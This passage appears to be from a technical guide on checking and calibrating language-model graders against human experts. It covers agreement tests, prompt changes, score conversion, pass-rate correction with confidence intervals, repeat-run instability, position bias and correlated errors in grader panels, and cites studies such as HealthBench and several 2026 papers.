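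Calderon and colleagues tried six models from 2024 on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, although GPT-4 had matched the experts there in Zheng and colleagues' study. That study's figure left out ties, and the later dataset had only about two expert labels per case, so the results do not contradict each other. Calderon and colleagues also note that a grader is unlikely to pass when the human annotators are inconsistent. A failure can therefore be a sign of unclear guidelines or a bad grader.

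The test requires the same people to label all the cases, which large projects often can't arrange. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. The method repeatedly draws a random sample of cases with three human labels each, swaps one human label for the grader's, and measures how the swap changes agreement among the labels. By default, disagreement may grow by no more than a tenth. If human agreement is 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect, disagreement is 0.40 and may rise to 0.44, so agreement may fall to 0.56. About 100 cases were often enough.

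The researchers tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The graders passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings (35.3%), and in 95 (47.3%) when each used its best prompt. Success depended mainly on the task.

Some acceptance rules are easier to pass with less data. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three senior physicians judged answers to 159 items, and each physician's macro F1 was calculated against the other two. The grader was acceptable if its macro F1 reached the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% confidence interval included their average. A small sample makes the second condition easier to meet because it widens the interval. The two annotator tests require evidence that the grader is not much worse than human annotators, so a small sample makes them harder to pass.

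None of these rules limits false passes, so a grader can be as good as a typical expert overall and still pass more bad replies than the refund team can accept. The team should therefore choose a maximum false-pass rate in advance and compare it with the top of the interval, not the estimate. If the maximum is 30%, the grader in the 100-case table has not yet met it, because its estimate is 25% but its interval extends to 40%.

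### How HealthBench compared its grader with physicians

HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025, tests models on 5,000 health conversations. A grader decides whether each answer meets criteria that physicians wrote, such as advising emergency care when it is needed. To check the grader, the researchers had physicians make a sample of the same decisions. Borgohain and Mariathas count 186 physicians and 29,511 cases, where each case pairs one answer with one criterion. Most cases were judged by exactly two physicians.

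GPT-4.1, the grader, reached a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians, lower than the 0.83 in the refund example. But the physicians split on 22.5% of cases, and the macro F1 between them ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the medical theme. Agreement between two physicians and agreement between the grader and a physician both fell between 55% and 75%. These results support the claim that GPT-4.1 was about as consistent with physicians as they were with one another. They don't show that the grader was right when the physicians disagreed, because when two physicians split there is no majority to compare it with.

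Later models have not clearly improved on that result. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measured self-preference on HealthBench and also tested five graders on the physicians' labels. The graders' balanced F1 scores were 0.61 for Gemma 3 27B, 0.64 for Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 0.68 for Qwen 3 235B.

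A smaller grader can do well on a different set of medical criteria. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, compared three graders with two groups of physicians on 82,500 decisions. The average macro F1 was 0.759 for a strict grader using GPT-5.1, 0.777 for the much smaller Qwen3-8B, and 0.826 for the benchmark's own grading model. The benchmark's model scored 0.844 against one group of physicians and 0.808 against the other, so a grader's score depends partly on which experts supplied the labels.

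Graders with similar F1 scores can also have opposite faults. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, compared five graders with HealthBench's physicians on 6,853 decisions. The table covers decisions on which the physicians agreed, and a pass means they marked the criterion as met. The kappas follow from the other columns and the share of these criteria that the physicians marked as met, which was 85.2%.

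| Grader | Agreement | True-pass rate | False-pass rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 85.2% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.7% | 96.3% | 55.4% | 0.48 |
| Nemotron-253B | 87.4% | 92.9% | 44.7% | 0.49 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.6% | 84.0% | 32.1% | 0.42 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79.1% | 80.7% | 30.5% | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 70.1% | 18.1% | 0.32 |

Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5 had the same F1 score in Pombal and colleagues' test, but Maverick passed more than half of the answers that should have failed, while GPT-5 passed fewer than one in five. Ranking the five models by agreement would put GPT-5 last, below a grader that passes everything. Kappa gives the grader that passes everything a score of zero, but it still ranks GPT-5 last among the models, because most answers in the set are good and GPT-5 wrongly fails 30% of them.

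*MAM-AI* uses gpt-oss-120b as its grader, partly because its pass rate was closest to the physicians' (3.8 points below their 77%) and partly because anyone can rerun an open model. That is a reasonable choice for estimating an average score, but a hospital using a grader to stop dangerous advice would have more reason to choose GPT-5 and have people recheck the good answers it fails.

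## Adjusting the grader and correcting its scores

A team that knows how its grader's scores differ from the experts' can change the grader's prompt, convert its scores to the experts' scale, or correct the overall pass rate without changing individual verdicts. It should work in that order, because changing the prompt also changes the grader's errors and invalidates any conversion or correction worked out for the old one. The team can fit a conversion on its tuning cases, but it should use held-out cases to measure the error rates for correcting the pass rate.

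### Clearer instructions

The refund team can replace a vague rubric item, such as "the reply is accurate and helpful", with narrower ones, such as "the reply gives the thirty-day limit" and "the reply mentions the exception for faulty goods". (A model can also rewrite a rubric without human labels, which may make grades more consistent but gives the grader no expert standard to match.)

Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, measured the effect of adding one sentence to a grader's instructions. They used 1,753 questions from RewardBench 2, a benchmark for graders, each with one correct answer and three worse ones. The grader scores each answer from 1 to 10 and succeeds only if the correct answer scores higher than all the others, so a tie for the highest score counts as a failure. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 71.7% of questions with the benchmark's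 general instructions, and on 74.7% with an extra sentence suited to the type of question, such as one asking it to check that the mathematical steps are correct. Lail and Markham fixed the sentences before collecting any data, so they could not have picked them based on the results.

The benefit depended on the grader. On mathematics questions, the extra sentence raised GPT-5.4 from 61.2% to 73.2% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 75.3% to 68.1%. When Lail and Markham averaged eight scores for each answer, Sonnet fell further, from 89.0% to 75.3%. A drop of almost 14 points is hard to put down to chance, even though the benchmark has only 183 mathematics questions. A sentence that looks sensible can make a grader worse, so the team has to test each added sentence on its tuning cases.

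Lail and Markham did not test the two other changes that Anthropic's guide recommends, an "Unknown" option and a separate call for each dimension of quality. An "Unknown" option only helps if the team decides what to do with the unknowns. If the team counts them as fails, the false-pass rate goes down but more good replies fail. If it sends them to a person, it should leave them out of the grader's error rates and report how many there were.

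A study of missing verdicts suggests how much such a rule can matter. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models grade feedback that models had written on students' faulty Python programs. About 9.7% of the verdicts were missing or unusable, often because the grader had not kept to the required format. When the researchers estimated each candidate's share of valid feedback from the graders' majority vote, their worst estimate was off by 14.8 percentage points. After they recovered most of the missing verdicts, the worst estimate was off by 4.8 points.

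Grading each dimension in its own call lets the team measure and correct the grader's errors on each one separately. A grader may be too harsh on tone and too lenient on accuracy, and these errors can cancel out in a combined score. With separate calls, grading 1,000 replies on three dimensions takes 3,000 calls.

### Scored examples in the prompt

Lail and Markham also tried putting a scored example in the prompt, much as human markers study anchor papers. For each question, they picked another question at random, had the grading model score one answer to it once, and added that question, answer and score to the prompt. The table gives GPT-5.4's success rate with each kind of example.

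| Scored example in the prompt | One score per answer | Average of eight scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| High: a correct answer | 72.4% | 81.0% |
| Low: an incorrect answer | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| Both: one of each | 72.8% | 81.5% |
| An answer from another category | 72.4% | 81.7% |

With one score per answer, the examples added 0.7 to 2.1 points, each with a margin of error of about 2 points. With eight scores, their effect ranged from a loss of 0.5 points to a gain of 0.2. An example from another category helped as much as a correct answer from the same category. Lail and Markham therefore suggest that the examples helped the grader use the scale more consistently in general, and that averaging eight scores had already removed most of the same noise. Over eight scores, combining a low example with the extra sentence gave 82.6%, slightly less than the 83.6% from the sentence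 alone.

These results are only weak evidence against putting anchor cases in the prompt. The model itself produced the score in each example, so a harsh grader would have been given a harshly scored example. RewardBench 2 also tests only whether the correct answer scores highest, so the experiment was not designed to show whether examples make a grader less harsh.

*The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (Reani, Zhang and Tian, 2026) used human scores instead. The study tested whether chatbots keep up a requested manner, either sarcastic or cold, over a 100-turn conversation, which required grading 90,000 replies. Five people first rated 36 replies on seven-point scales and gave a short reason for each rating. There was one reply for each combination of three manners (including the chatbot's default), four subjects and three stages of the conversation. For each new reply, the system retrieved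 three of the 36, matched by manner, subject and stage, and gave the grader all five people's ratings and reasons, which included their disagreements as well as their typical score.

The researchers then compared the grader with the average of the five raters on held-out replies:

| Quality | Correlation between pairs of raters | Correlation between grader and raters' average | Grader's average error in points |
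|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.8 |
| Negative emotion | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.7 |
| Inappropriate communication | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.6 |
| Empathic language | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.4 |
| Human-likeness | 0.67 | 0.54 | 2.0 |

The grader did well on four of the five qualities, although the comparison slightly favors it because an average of five people's ratings is steadier than one person's rating. On human-likeness, it was off by two points on a seven-point scale, and the raters also agreed less with each other. The table can't show how much the examples contributed. To find out, a team would have to grade the same replies with and without them.

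Choosing examples by manner also carries a risk. The grader was given a reply from a chatbot told to be cold alongside other cold replies, which people had probably rated low on empathy. Those examples may have pushed the grader towards the expected score and exaggerated the differences between manners. Each rated reply also stood for 2,500 of the 90,000, so one odd example could affect many scores. The refund team can avoid the first problem by matching examples to the customer's question and never to the candidate that wrote the reply.

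### Converting raw scores to the experts' scale

If a grader is still too harsh or too timid after these changes, the team can leave its prompt unchanged and convert its scores. The anchor cases show, for example, what score the experts usually give to a reply that the grader scores 7.

**A straight line.** The simplest conversion multiplies the grader's score *j* by one number and adds another:

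converted score = a + b × j

The usual method, least squares, chooses *a* and *b* to make the squared differences from the experts' scores *h* as small as possible:

b = Σ(j − mean j)(h − mean h) / Σ(j − mean j)²

a = mean h − b × mean j

The timid grader in the earlier example gave 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 to replies that the experts scored 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The top of the fraction is 20 and the bottom is 10, so *b* is 2 and *a* is 6 − 2 × 6 = −6. The grader's 4 becomes 2 and its 8 becomes 10, which matches the experts' scores exactly. For the harsh grader, *b* is 1 and *a* is 2, so the line adds two points to each score.

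Real scores don't fall exactly on a line, so least squares pulls the converted scores towards the average. If the grader's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the experts', the converted scores have the same average as the experts' but only half the spread.

**Isotonic regression** replaces the straight line with a weaker assumption, that a higher grader score should never convert to a lower expert score. Suppose a grader scores replies from 1 to 5, and the team has ten anchor cases at each score. The experts' averages are 1.5, 2.0, 3.6, 3.2 and 4.6. Because the average falls between the grader's 3 and its 4, the method merges those two groups and gives both their joint average, 3.4. It repeats this until no falls remain. The final conversion is 1.5, 2.0, 3.4, 3.4 and 4.6, so replies that scored 3 and 4 are now tied.

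**Quantile matching.** Test designers have long used this method to put different versions of an exam on one scale. It matches scores by their rank within each distribution. The team counts what share of the anchor cases the grader scored at or below each point, and does the same for the experts:

| Score | Grader: share at or below | Experts: share at or below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 30% |
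| 3 | 30% | 60% |
| 4 | 60% | 85% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

The grader gave 30% of replies a 3 or less, and the experts gave 30% a 2 or less, so the grader's 3 becomes a 2. In the same way, its 2 becomes a 1 and its 4 becomes a 3. Its 5 stays a 5, although the grader gave a 5 to 40% of replies and the experts gave it to only 15%. No conversion can separate the good replies from the excellent ones, because the grader gave both the same score.

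Quantile matching doesn't use the pairing between the two sets of scores. Random grader scores could therefore be converted to almost the same distribution as the experts' scores while being wrong for most replies, so the team still has to check the converted scores case by case.

### How well the conversions work

*Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compares 17 conversion methods on five datasets with human scores from 1 to 5. The graders were GPT-5, Kimi K3 and two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-30B. The paper's version of quantile matching updates its counts after each new anchor case, so a team can start using it before collecting all the anchor cases. The table gives median results on held-out cases. The distribution gap is the average distance, in points, that scores would have to move for the grader's distribution to match the experts'. The figures for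 raw scores are calculated from the improvements reported in the paper.

| Method | Average error in points | Distribution gap | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | about 0.77 | about 0.36 | about 42% |
| Straight line | 0.55 | 0.36 | 56% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.57 | 0.40 | 57% |
| Quantile matching | 0.53 | 0.26 | 55% |

All three conversions removed more than a quarter of the average error, and they differ little in error and exact matches. Quantile matching is clearly better than the others only at reducing the distribution gap, which it is designed to do. That is useful if the team wants to report what share of replies deserve a 5. If the team only wants individual scores to be closer to the experts', a straight-line conversion is nearly as good and easier to explain.

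None of this improved the grader's ranking of the replies. The median rank correlation with human scores was 0.494 both before and after conversion. This is expected for the three methods described here, which can create ties but cannot reverse the order of two replies. A team whose grader prefers the wrong replies has to change the prompt or choose another model.

The methods needed fairly few anchor cases. Subasic and colleagues compared rules for deciding when to stop collecting them, and found that stopping at 100 or 200 worked better than five rules meant to detect when the error had levelled off. The typical error after 200 cases was about the same as with the whole pool, and after 100 it was about 2% higher, which is 0.01 points on an error of half a point.

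These numbers apply to a single conversion. One of the five datasets, BiGGen Bench, uses a different rubric for each question, and no method got its error as low there as most methods did on the other four. The researchers recommend a separate conversion for each task or rubric item, which is another reason to grade one dimension per call.

Conversion can also make a cheaper grader good enough. Averaged over all the methods, it closed 84% of the gap in error between GPT-OSS-20b and GPT-5, leaving a difference of about 0.02 points. But the gap between GPT-5 and a very small model, Qwen3.5-2b, grew from 0.08 to 0.20 points. Up to 20% of that model's outputs could not be processed, which may partly explain the increase.

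A conversion that predicts the experts' score from the grader's also depends on the mix of cases. In the refund team's 100 anchor cases, the grader passed 64 replies, of which 54 (84%) were good. On live traffic with 95% good replies, about 99% of the replies it passed would be good. A team that fits a conversion on an anchor set with many bad replies should therefore weight the cases to match real use.

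### Correcting the pass rate

Often the team needs only the share of a candidate's replies that are good, rather than a better verdict on each one. It can calculate that share from the grader's pass rate and its two error rates. The formula uses two terms from medical testing. Sensitivity is the true-pass rate, which is 90% for the refund team's grader. Specificity is the share of bad replies that the grader fails, which is 75% because its false-pass rate is 25%.

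The replies that the grader passes are a mixture of good replies that it passed correctly and bad ones that it passed by mistake:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

observed rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

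Suppose the grader passes 51% of one candidate's replies and 77% of another's. The denominator is 0.90 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.65, so the first candidate's true rate is (0.51 − 0.25) / 0.65 = 40%, and the second's is (0.77 − 0.25) / 0.65 = 80%. The true gap is 40 points, but the uncorrected scores show only 26. The weaker candidate's score was too high because the grader passed many bad replies, and the stronger one's was too low because the grader failed some of its many good replies. With these error rates, the raw pass rate is correct only when about 71% of replies are good.

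If the error rates are the same for every candidate, the correction changes the gaps between their scores but never their ranking. The correction also doesn't identify which verdicts were wrong, so it can't help a team that wants to stop a bad reply before a customer reads it.

### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The formula comes from a 1978 paper on medical screening by Rogan and Gladen. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for model graders, with a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the error rates as well as in the pass rate. If the team has graded *n* replies and has *m₁* good and *m₀* bad anchor cases, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

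[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

where *p* is the observed rate, θ the corrected rate, *q₁* the sensitivity and *q₀* the specificity. The three terms at the top come from the graded replies, the bad anchor cases and the good ones. Lee and colleagues also add a few imaginary cases to each count, which makes the interval more reliable for small samples.

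Suppose the refund team has graded 1,000 replies from each candidate and has its 60 good and 40 bad anchor cases. The interval for the corrected pass rate runs from about 23% to 53% for the weaker candidate and from about 70% to 93% for the stronger one. An ordinary interval around the weaker candidate's raw pass rate would run only from 48% to 54%, which excludes the corrected rate of 40%.

Grading more replies would barely help, because about three-quarters of the uncertainty for the weaker candidate comes from having only 40 bad anchor cases. Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing the labelling between good and bad cases:

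m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁)]

The rule is most accurate for graders with few errors. Under the rule, about 60 of the refund team's 100 anchor cases should be bad when the team measures the weaker candidate, but only about 32 when it measures the stronger one. The team can first label ten good and ten bad cases to roughly estimate the error rates.

In simulations with 1,000 graded replies and 200 anchor cases, the interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time, as it should. The ordinary interval almost never contained it, except at a few true rates. The researchers then used GPT-4.1-mini to estimate six models' win rates on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of answers. The intervals contained the human win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 points wide on average.

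With intervals that wide, it may be better for the experts to simply label a random sample of the candidate's replies. With 100 such labels, the refund team would know the weaker candidate's rate to within about 10 points, which is more precise than the corrected estimate. Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction is more precise, assuming the grader can score unlimited replies. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to be above about 85%. If both are 90%, the correction is more precise for true rates between 17% and 83%. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

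The main reason to use the correction is therefore that the team can reuse its anchor cases. Measuring ten candidates with 100 expert labels each takes 1,000 labels, but the correction can use the same 100 anchor cases for all ten. Reusing them works only if the grader makes errors at the same rates on every candidate's replies.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another method combines the grader's verdicts with expert labels on the replies being measured. Prediction-powered inference starts with the grader's pass rate on all the replies and adds the average difference between experts and grader on a labelled sample:

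true rate ≈ grader's rate on all replies + (experts' rate on the sample − grader's rate on the sample)

Suppose the grader passes 51% of the weaker candidate's 1,000 replies. The experts label a random 100 of them and pass 41, while the grader passes 52 of the same 100. The grader's pass rate is 11 points too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate of the candidate's pass rate is 51 − 11 = 40%.

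A refined version, PPI++, decides how much weight to give the grader. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes it as

true rate ≈ experts' rate on the sample + λ × (grader's rate on all replies − grader's rate on the sample)

The method uses the weight λ that makes the estimate most precise. A λ of 1 gives the original formula, while a λ of 0 uses only the experts' labels, so a useless grader does little harm. With the refund grader's error rates, 100 labels and 1,000 graded replies, the method would reduce the margin of error for the weaker candidate from about 10 points to about 8.

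The sample has to represent the replies being measured. The refund team's anchor set does not, because it contains extra bad replies. On that set, the grader's pass rate was only 4 points above the experts'. Subtracting 4 points from the two candidates' pass rates would give 47% and 73%, but the true rates are 40% and 80%, so the adjustment would move the stronger candidate's rate further from the true one.

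Lee and colleagues showed this failure in a simulation that kept the true pass rate at 50% and varied the share of good cases in the anchor set from 25% to 75%. Prediction-powered inference was biased whenever that share differed from 50%, while the formula based on sensitivity and specificity was not. The formula therefore suits a team with a shared anchor set, as long as the grader's error rates are stable. Prediction-powered inference doesn't need stable error rates, and it suits a team that has fresh random labels for each candidate.

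### Using candidates that people have already graded

A company that has tested earlier models may have human labels for all of their outputs. Jain and colleagues used such labels to estimate the quality of a new candidate. The same 14 models served as graders and candidates, and each had written feedback on 366 programs by high-school students. People labelled the feedback from six of the models. AICET's *Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations*, a summary from the research group, puts the work of labelling five sets at about 200 hours.

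Most of the graders accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Their overall accuracy was still high because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of invalid feedback, but that was only 53.5%, and it accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback.

To correct for these errors, the researchers applied the same equation for the observed pass rate to every pair of candidate and grader at once. This gave them 196 observed pass rates and 42 unknowns: a true rate for each of the 14 candidates, and a sensitivity and a specificity for each of the 14 graders. A program searched for the values that best reproduced the observed rates, with a penalty for departing from the values known from human labels. The penalty was heaviest for specificity, where the graders were weakest.

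Without any human labels, the worst estimate of a candidate's true rate was off by 15.8 points, because the program could not detect that the graders were too generous. Labels for one candidate reduced the worst error to about 2.8 points, which was the worst error of the best voting rule. That rule marked feedback as invalid if at least four of the 14 graders rejected it. With labels for five candidates, the researchers report a maximum error of 1.2 points.

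That last figure looks better than it is, partly because it is an average error, while the 2.8 points is the worst of six. Only six candidates had labels, so using five of them left one to test on. The "maximum" was the error on that one candidate, which the researchers averaged over the six possible choices. Five of the six candidates also had similar true rates, between 92.8% and 95.4%, and guessing the average of the other five would have been off by only 2.3 points on average. The method did better than that guess, but a stronger test would need candidates that differ more.

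### When the correction fails

The correction can go badly wrong if the grader's error rates differ between candidates. Suppose 45% of candidate A's replies are good and 40% of candidate B's. The grader has its usual error rates on A, so it passes about 54% of A's replies. B writes in a polished style that hides its mistakes, so the grader passes 40% of B's bad replies instead of the usual 25%, and 60% of B's replies overall. The correction formula assumes the usual error rates for both candidates, so it gives 45% for A and 54% for B. The raw scores put B, the worse candidate, ahead by 6 points, and the correction increases that lead to 9.

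Fiedler found this problem in real data. He had two graders mark answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark. He summarised each grader's quality as J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. A perfect grader has a J of 1, and a grader that passes good and bad answers at the same rate has a J of 0.

| Subject | Grader | J on Gemma 3 12B's answers | J on Qwen 2.5 7B's answers |
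|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both graders were much worse at judging Gemma 3's answers than Qwen's. One comparison that used the same error rates for both candidates put the wrong one ahead, with a confidence interval that excluded the correct order. Gemma 4 is related to Gemma 3, but the family connection can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral Large had the same difficulty. (If a grader is more lenient towards its own output, shared error rates will be wrong for that output too.)

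New kinds of output cause the same problem over time. If the refund team's candidate starts answering in Spanish and all the anchor cases are in English, the team doesn't know the grader's error rates on the new replies. A corrected pass rate below zero is one warning sign. If the grader passes only 20% of a candidate's replies, the formula gives (0.20 − 0.25) / 0.65, or about −8%. Chance can produce a slightly negative figure, but one far below zero means the error rates from the anchor cases probably don't apply.

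When a grader is close to chance, correcting its scores magnifies errors, because the correction divides by J. With the refund grader's J of 0.65, a 1-point error in the observed pass rate becomes an error of about 1.5 points in the corrected rate. A grader that passes 96% of good outputs and fails 25% of bad ones, like many in Jain and colleagues' study, has a J of 0.21, so the same error grows to almost 5 points. With a J of 0.09, it grows to about 11 points. In one of Fiedler's simulations, where the grader had a J of 0.3 on one candidate and 0.6 on the other, correcting with shared error rates made the comparison more biased than leaving the scores alone. PPI++ did better because it used separate labels for each candidate.

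Having too few anchor cases can make a corrected score as unreliable as having a poor grader. With 40 bad anchor cases, the refund team could only place the false-pass rate between 14% and 40%. An observed pass rate of 51% corrects to 49% if the true false-pass rate is 14%, but to 22% if it is 40%.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each candidate, with a confidence interval for the difference between candidates. An interval that excludes zero rules out shared error rates. Sharing may still be unsafe when the interval includes zero, because a small sample makes the interval wide. The check needs some labelled replies from every candidate, which reduces the saving from a shared anchor set. If the error rates differ, the team can use those labels to start a separate random sample for each candidate and switch to prediction-powered inference, provided it drew the replies at random.

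## Keeping grades consistent across runs, graders and time

A correction based on the anchor cases works only while the grader keeps making the same errors. But a grader can judge the same reply differently from one run to the next, two graders can use the same scale differently, and a provider can replace the model behind a grader without changing the model's name.

### Repeated runs of one grader

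A language model writes its answer piece by piece, choosing each piece from several likely continuations. A setting called temperature controls how random each choice is. At a temperature of 0, the model should always choose the most likely continuation, so the same prompt should always give the same verdict.

Setting a grader's temperature to 0 often doesn't make its verdicts repeatable. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how often repeated verdicts flipped. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Even at 0, GPT-4.1-mini's verdict was unstable on 7 of 29 questions. The likely cause is that a provider's computers process many requests together, which creates tiny rounding differences that can change a close choice.

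Graders differ widely in how consistently they score the same output. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) ran Claude Haiku 4.5 three times at temperature 0 and got identical scores in 94% of cases. *Rating Roulette* (2025) tested three graders on MT-Bench, and the most consistent, Qwen 3, gave the same judgement on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases.

Newer models' grades also vary between runs. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had five graders score part of the study's material three times. On news summaries scored from 1 to 5, two runs of the same grader gave different scores 2% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, 9% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 25% for GPT-6 Luna. On pass-or-fail medical criteria, the figures were 0%, 3% and 9%, partly because having only two possible verdicts leaves less room to differ.

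Verdicts are least stable on close calls. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), a small Qwen3 model judging pairs of answers had an instability score of about 0.13 on easy pairs and 0.38 on hard ones. The score hardly changed as the temperature rose from 0.1 to 0.9. The refund team should set the temperature to 0 if the model allows it, then grade its anchor cases three times and count the verdicts that change, most of which will probably be on borderline replies.

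### What averaging repeats can fix

If one run has reliability *ρ* (the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the outputs and not from chance), the average of *k* runs has reliability

k × ρ / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

*Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro score 20 of GPT-5's solutions to a space-mission design problem five times each. A single run had a reliability of 0.748 and the average of five runs had 0.937, exactly as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts. The formula gives 0.86 for two runs, so the first extra run helps most.

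Averaging reduces only the part of the error that changes between runs. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's university entrance exam. Each model scored every essay three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. A single score typically varied by about 43 points between runs. Averaging nine runs would reduce that to about 14 points, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 would still score essays an average of 189 points lower than the human markers did.

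The same thing happens with pass-or-fail verdicts. Suppose the refund team's grader passes a certain faulty reply in 80% of runs. If the team takes the majority verdict of five runs, the reply passes 94% of the time. Repeats make the grader's usual verdict more likely to be the final one, even when it is wrong.

Grading the same replies repeatedly is also a poor use of a limited budget when the team wants only a candidate's average score. Grading 1,000 different replies once gives a more precise average than grading 200 replies five times, because new replies reduce both the run-to-run noise and the effect of chance variation in which replies the team sampled.

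Small differences between candidates remain hard to establish even with repeated grading. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, had GPT-4o Mini grade 200 items per task ten times. The 95% intervals for the average scores were between 0.009 and 0.021 wide, which is narrow enough to separate strong models from weak ones but about as wide as the typical gap between neighbours in the ranking. *MÖVE* therefore recommends reading the ranking as broad tiers.

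### The order of two answers

Repeats in one order cannot expose position bias. Swapping the answers can, but some verdicts would have changed anyway. Ye and colleagues measured both effects on 439 pairs of answers at a temperature of 0.7:

| Grader | Same verdict when repeated | Same verdict when swapped |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90.6% | 56.6% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 77.6% |
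| GLM-4 | 88.4% | 78.1% |
| Claude 3.5 | 91.5% | 83.2% |
| Qwen2 | 90.4% | 76.0% |

GPT-4-Turbo changed its verdict on 18% of pairs when the two answers were swapped, but also on 14% when the same comparison was repeated unchanged, so most of its apparent position bias may be noise. For ChatGPT, the difference between the two rates is 34 points, which is clearly an effect of order. These are old models, and several recent ones show almost no position bias in Norman and colleagues' tests, but comparing the two rates is still the right way to check a new grader.

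If the team can make four calls per pair, it can ask twice in each order instead of once and treat an answer that wins all four as a clear winner.

### Different graders, different scales

Sunkavalli's 12 graders scored the same essays with the same rubric. The most lenient, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human scores, and Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below, a spread of 219 points. Yet the graders' correlations with the human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56. A team that chose a grader by correlation would not see that the scales differed.

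Models' average scores differ far more than those of trained human raters. In a second collection, made up of English school essays, the two human raters for each set differed in average score by at most 1% of the scale, while the models' averages spanned 15% to 33% of it.

A team can't replace one grader with another halfway through a comparison, and it has to watch for missing scores when it averages several graders. Suppose a panel consists of Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Opus 4.5 (127 points below the human scores) and Sonnet 4.6. Its average is about 95 points too low. If Sonnet 4.6 fails to return a score for some essays, the average of the other two is only about 49 points too low, so those essays gain 47 points just because a score is missing.

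### Why a panel helps less than its size suggests

The case for a panel is that different graders make different mistakes, which cancel out. This works less well the more often the graders make the same mistake.

Suppose each grader's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two graders have correlation *r*. The variance of the average error of *n* graders is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

If the errors were independent, *m* graders would have an average error with variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent graders that the panel is worth:

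m = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Five graders with an error correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5, independent graders. Adding more graders with the same correlation r can't raise this number above 1/r, which here is about 1.7.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation between the errors of nine model graders from seven families. The graders decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 sentence pairs had answers from 100 people, and the majority's answer counted as correct. The average correlation between two graders' errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent graders.

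Unanimity was therefore weaker evidence of a correct answer than it seemed. All nine gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. If their errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong.

Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since the people often disagreed too. But ambiguity can't explain the whole result, because Kohli found a similar correlation on RewardBench, where graders choose the better of two answers and the correct choice is known in advance.

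Two other projects used the same formula. *SynthAVE* (2026) combined several models and prompts into 21 graders that checked labels for products in online shops. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) used ten models with downloadable weights. The last correlation in the table follows from the panel's reported worth.

| Panel | Graders | Average error correlation | Worth in independent graders |
|---|---|---|---|
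| Kohli, sentence pairs | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Kohli, RewardBench | 9 | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
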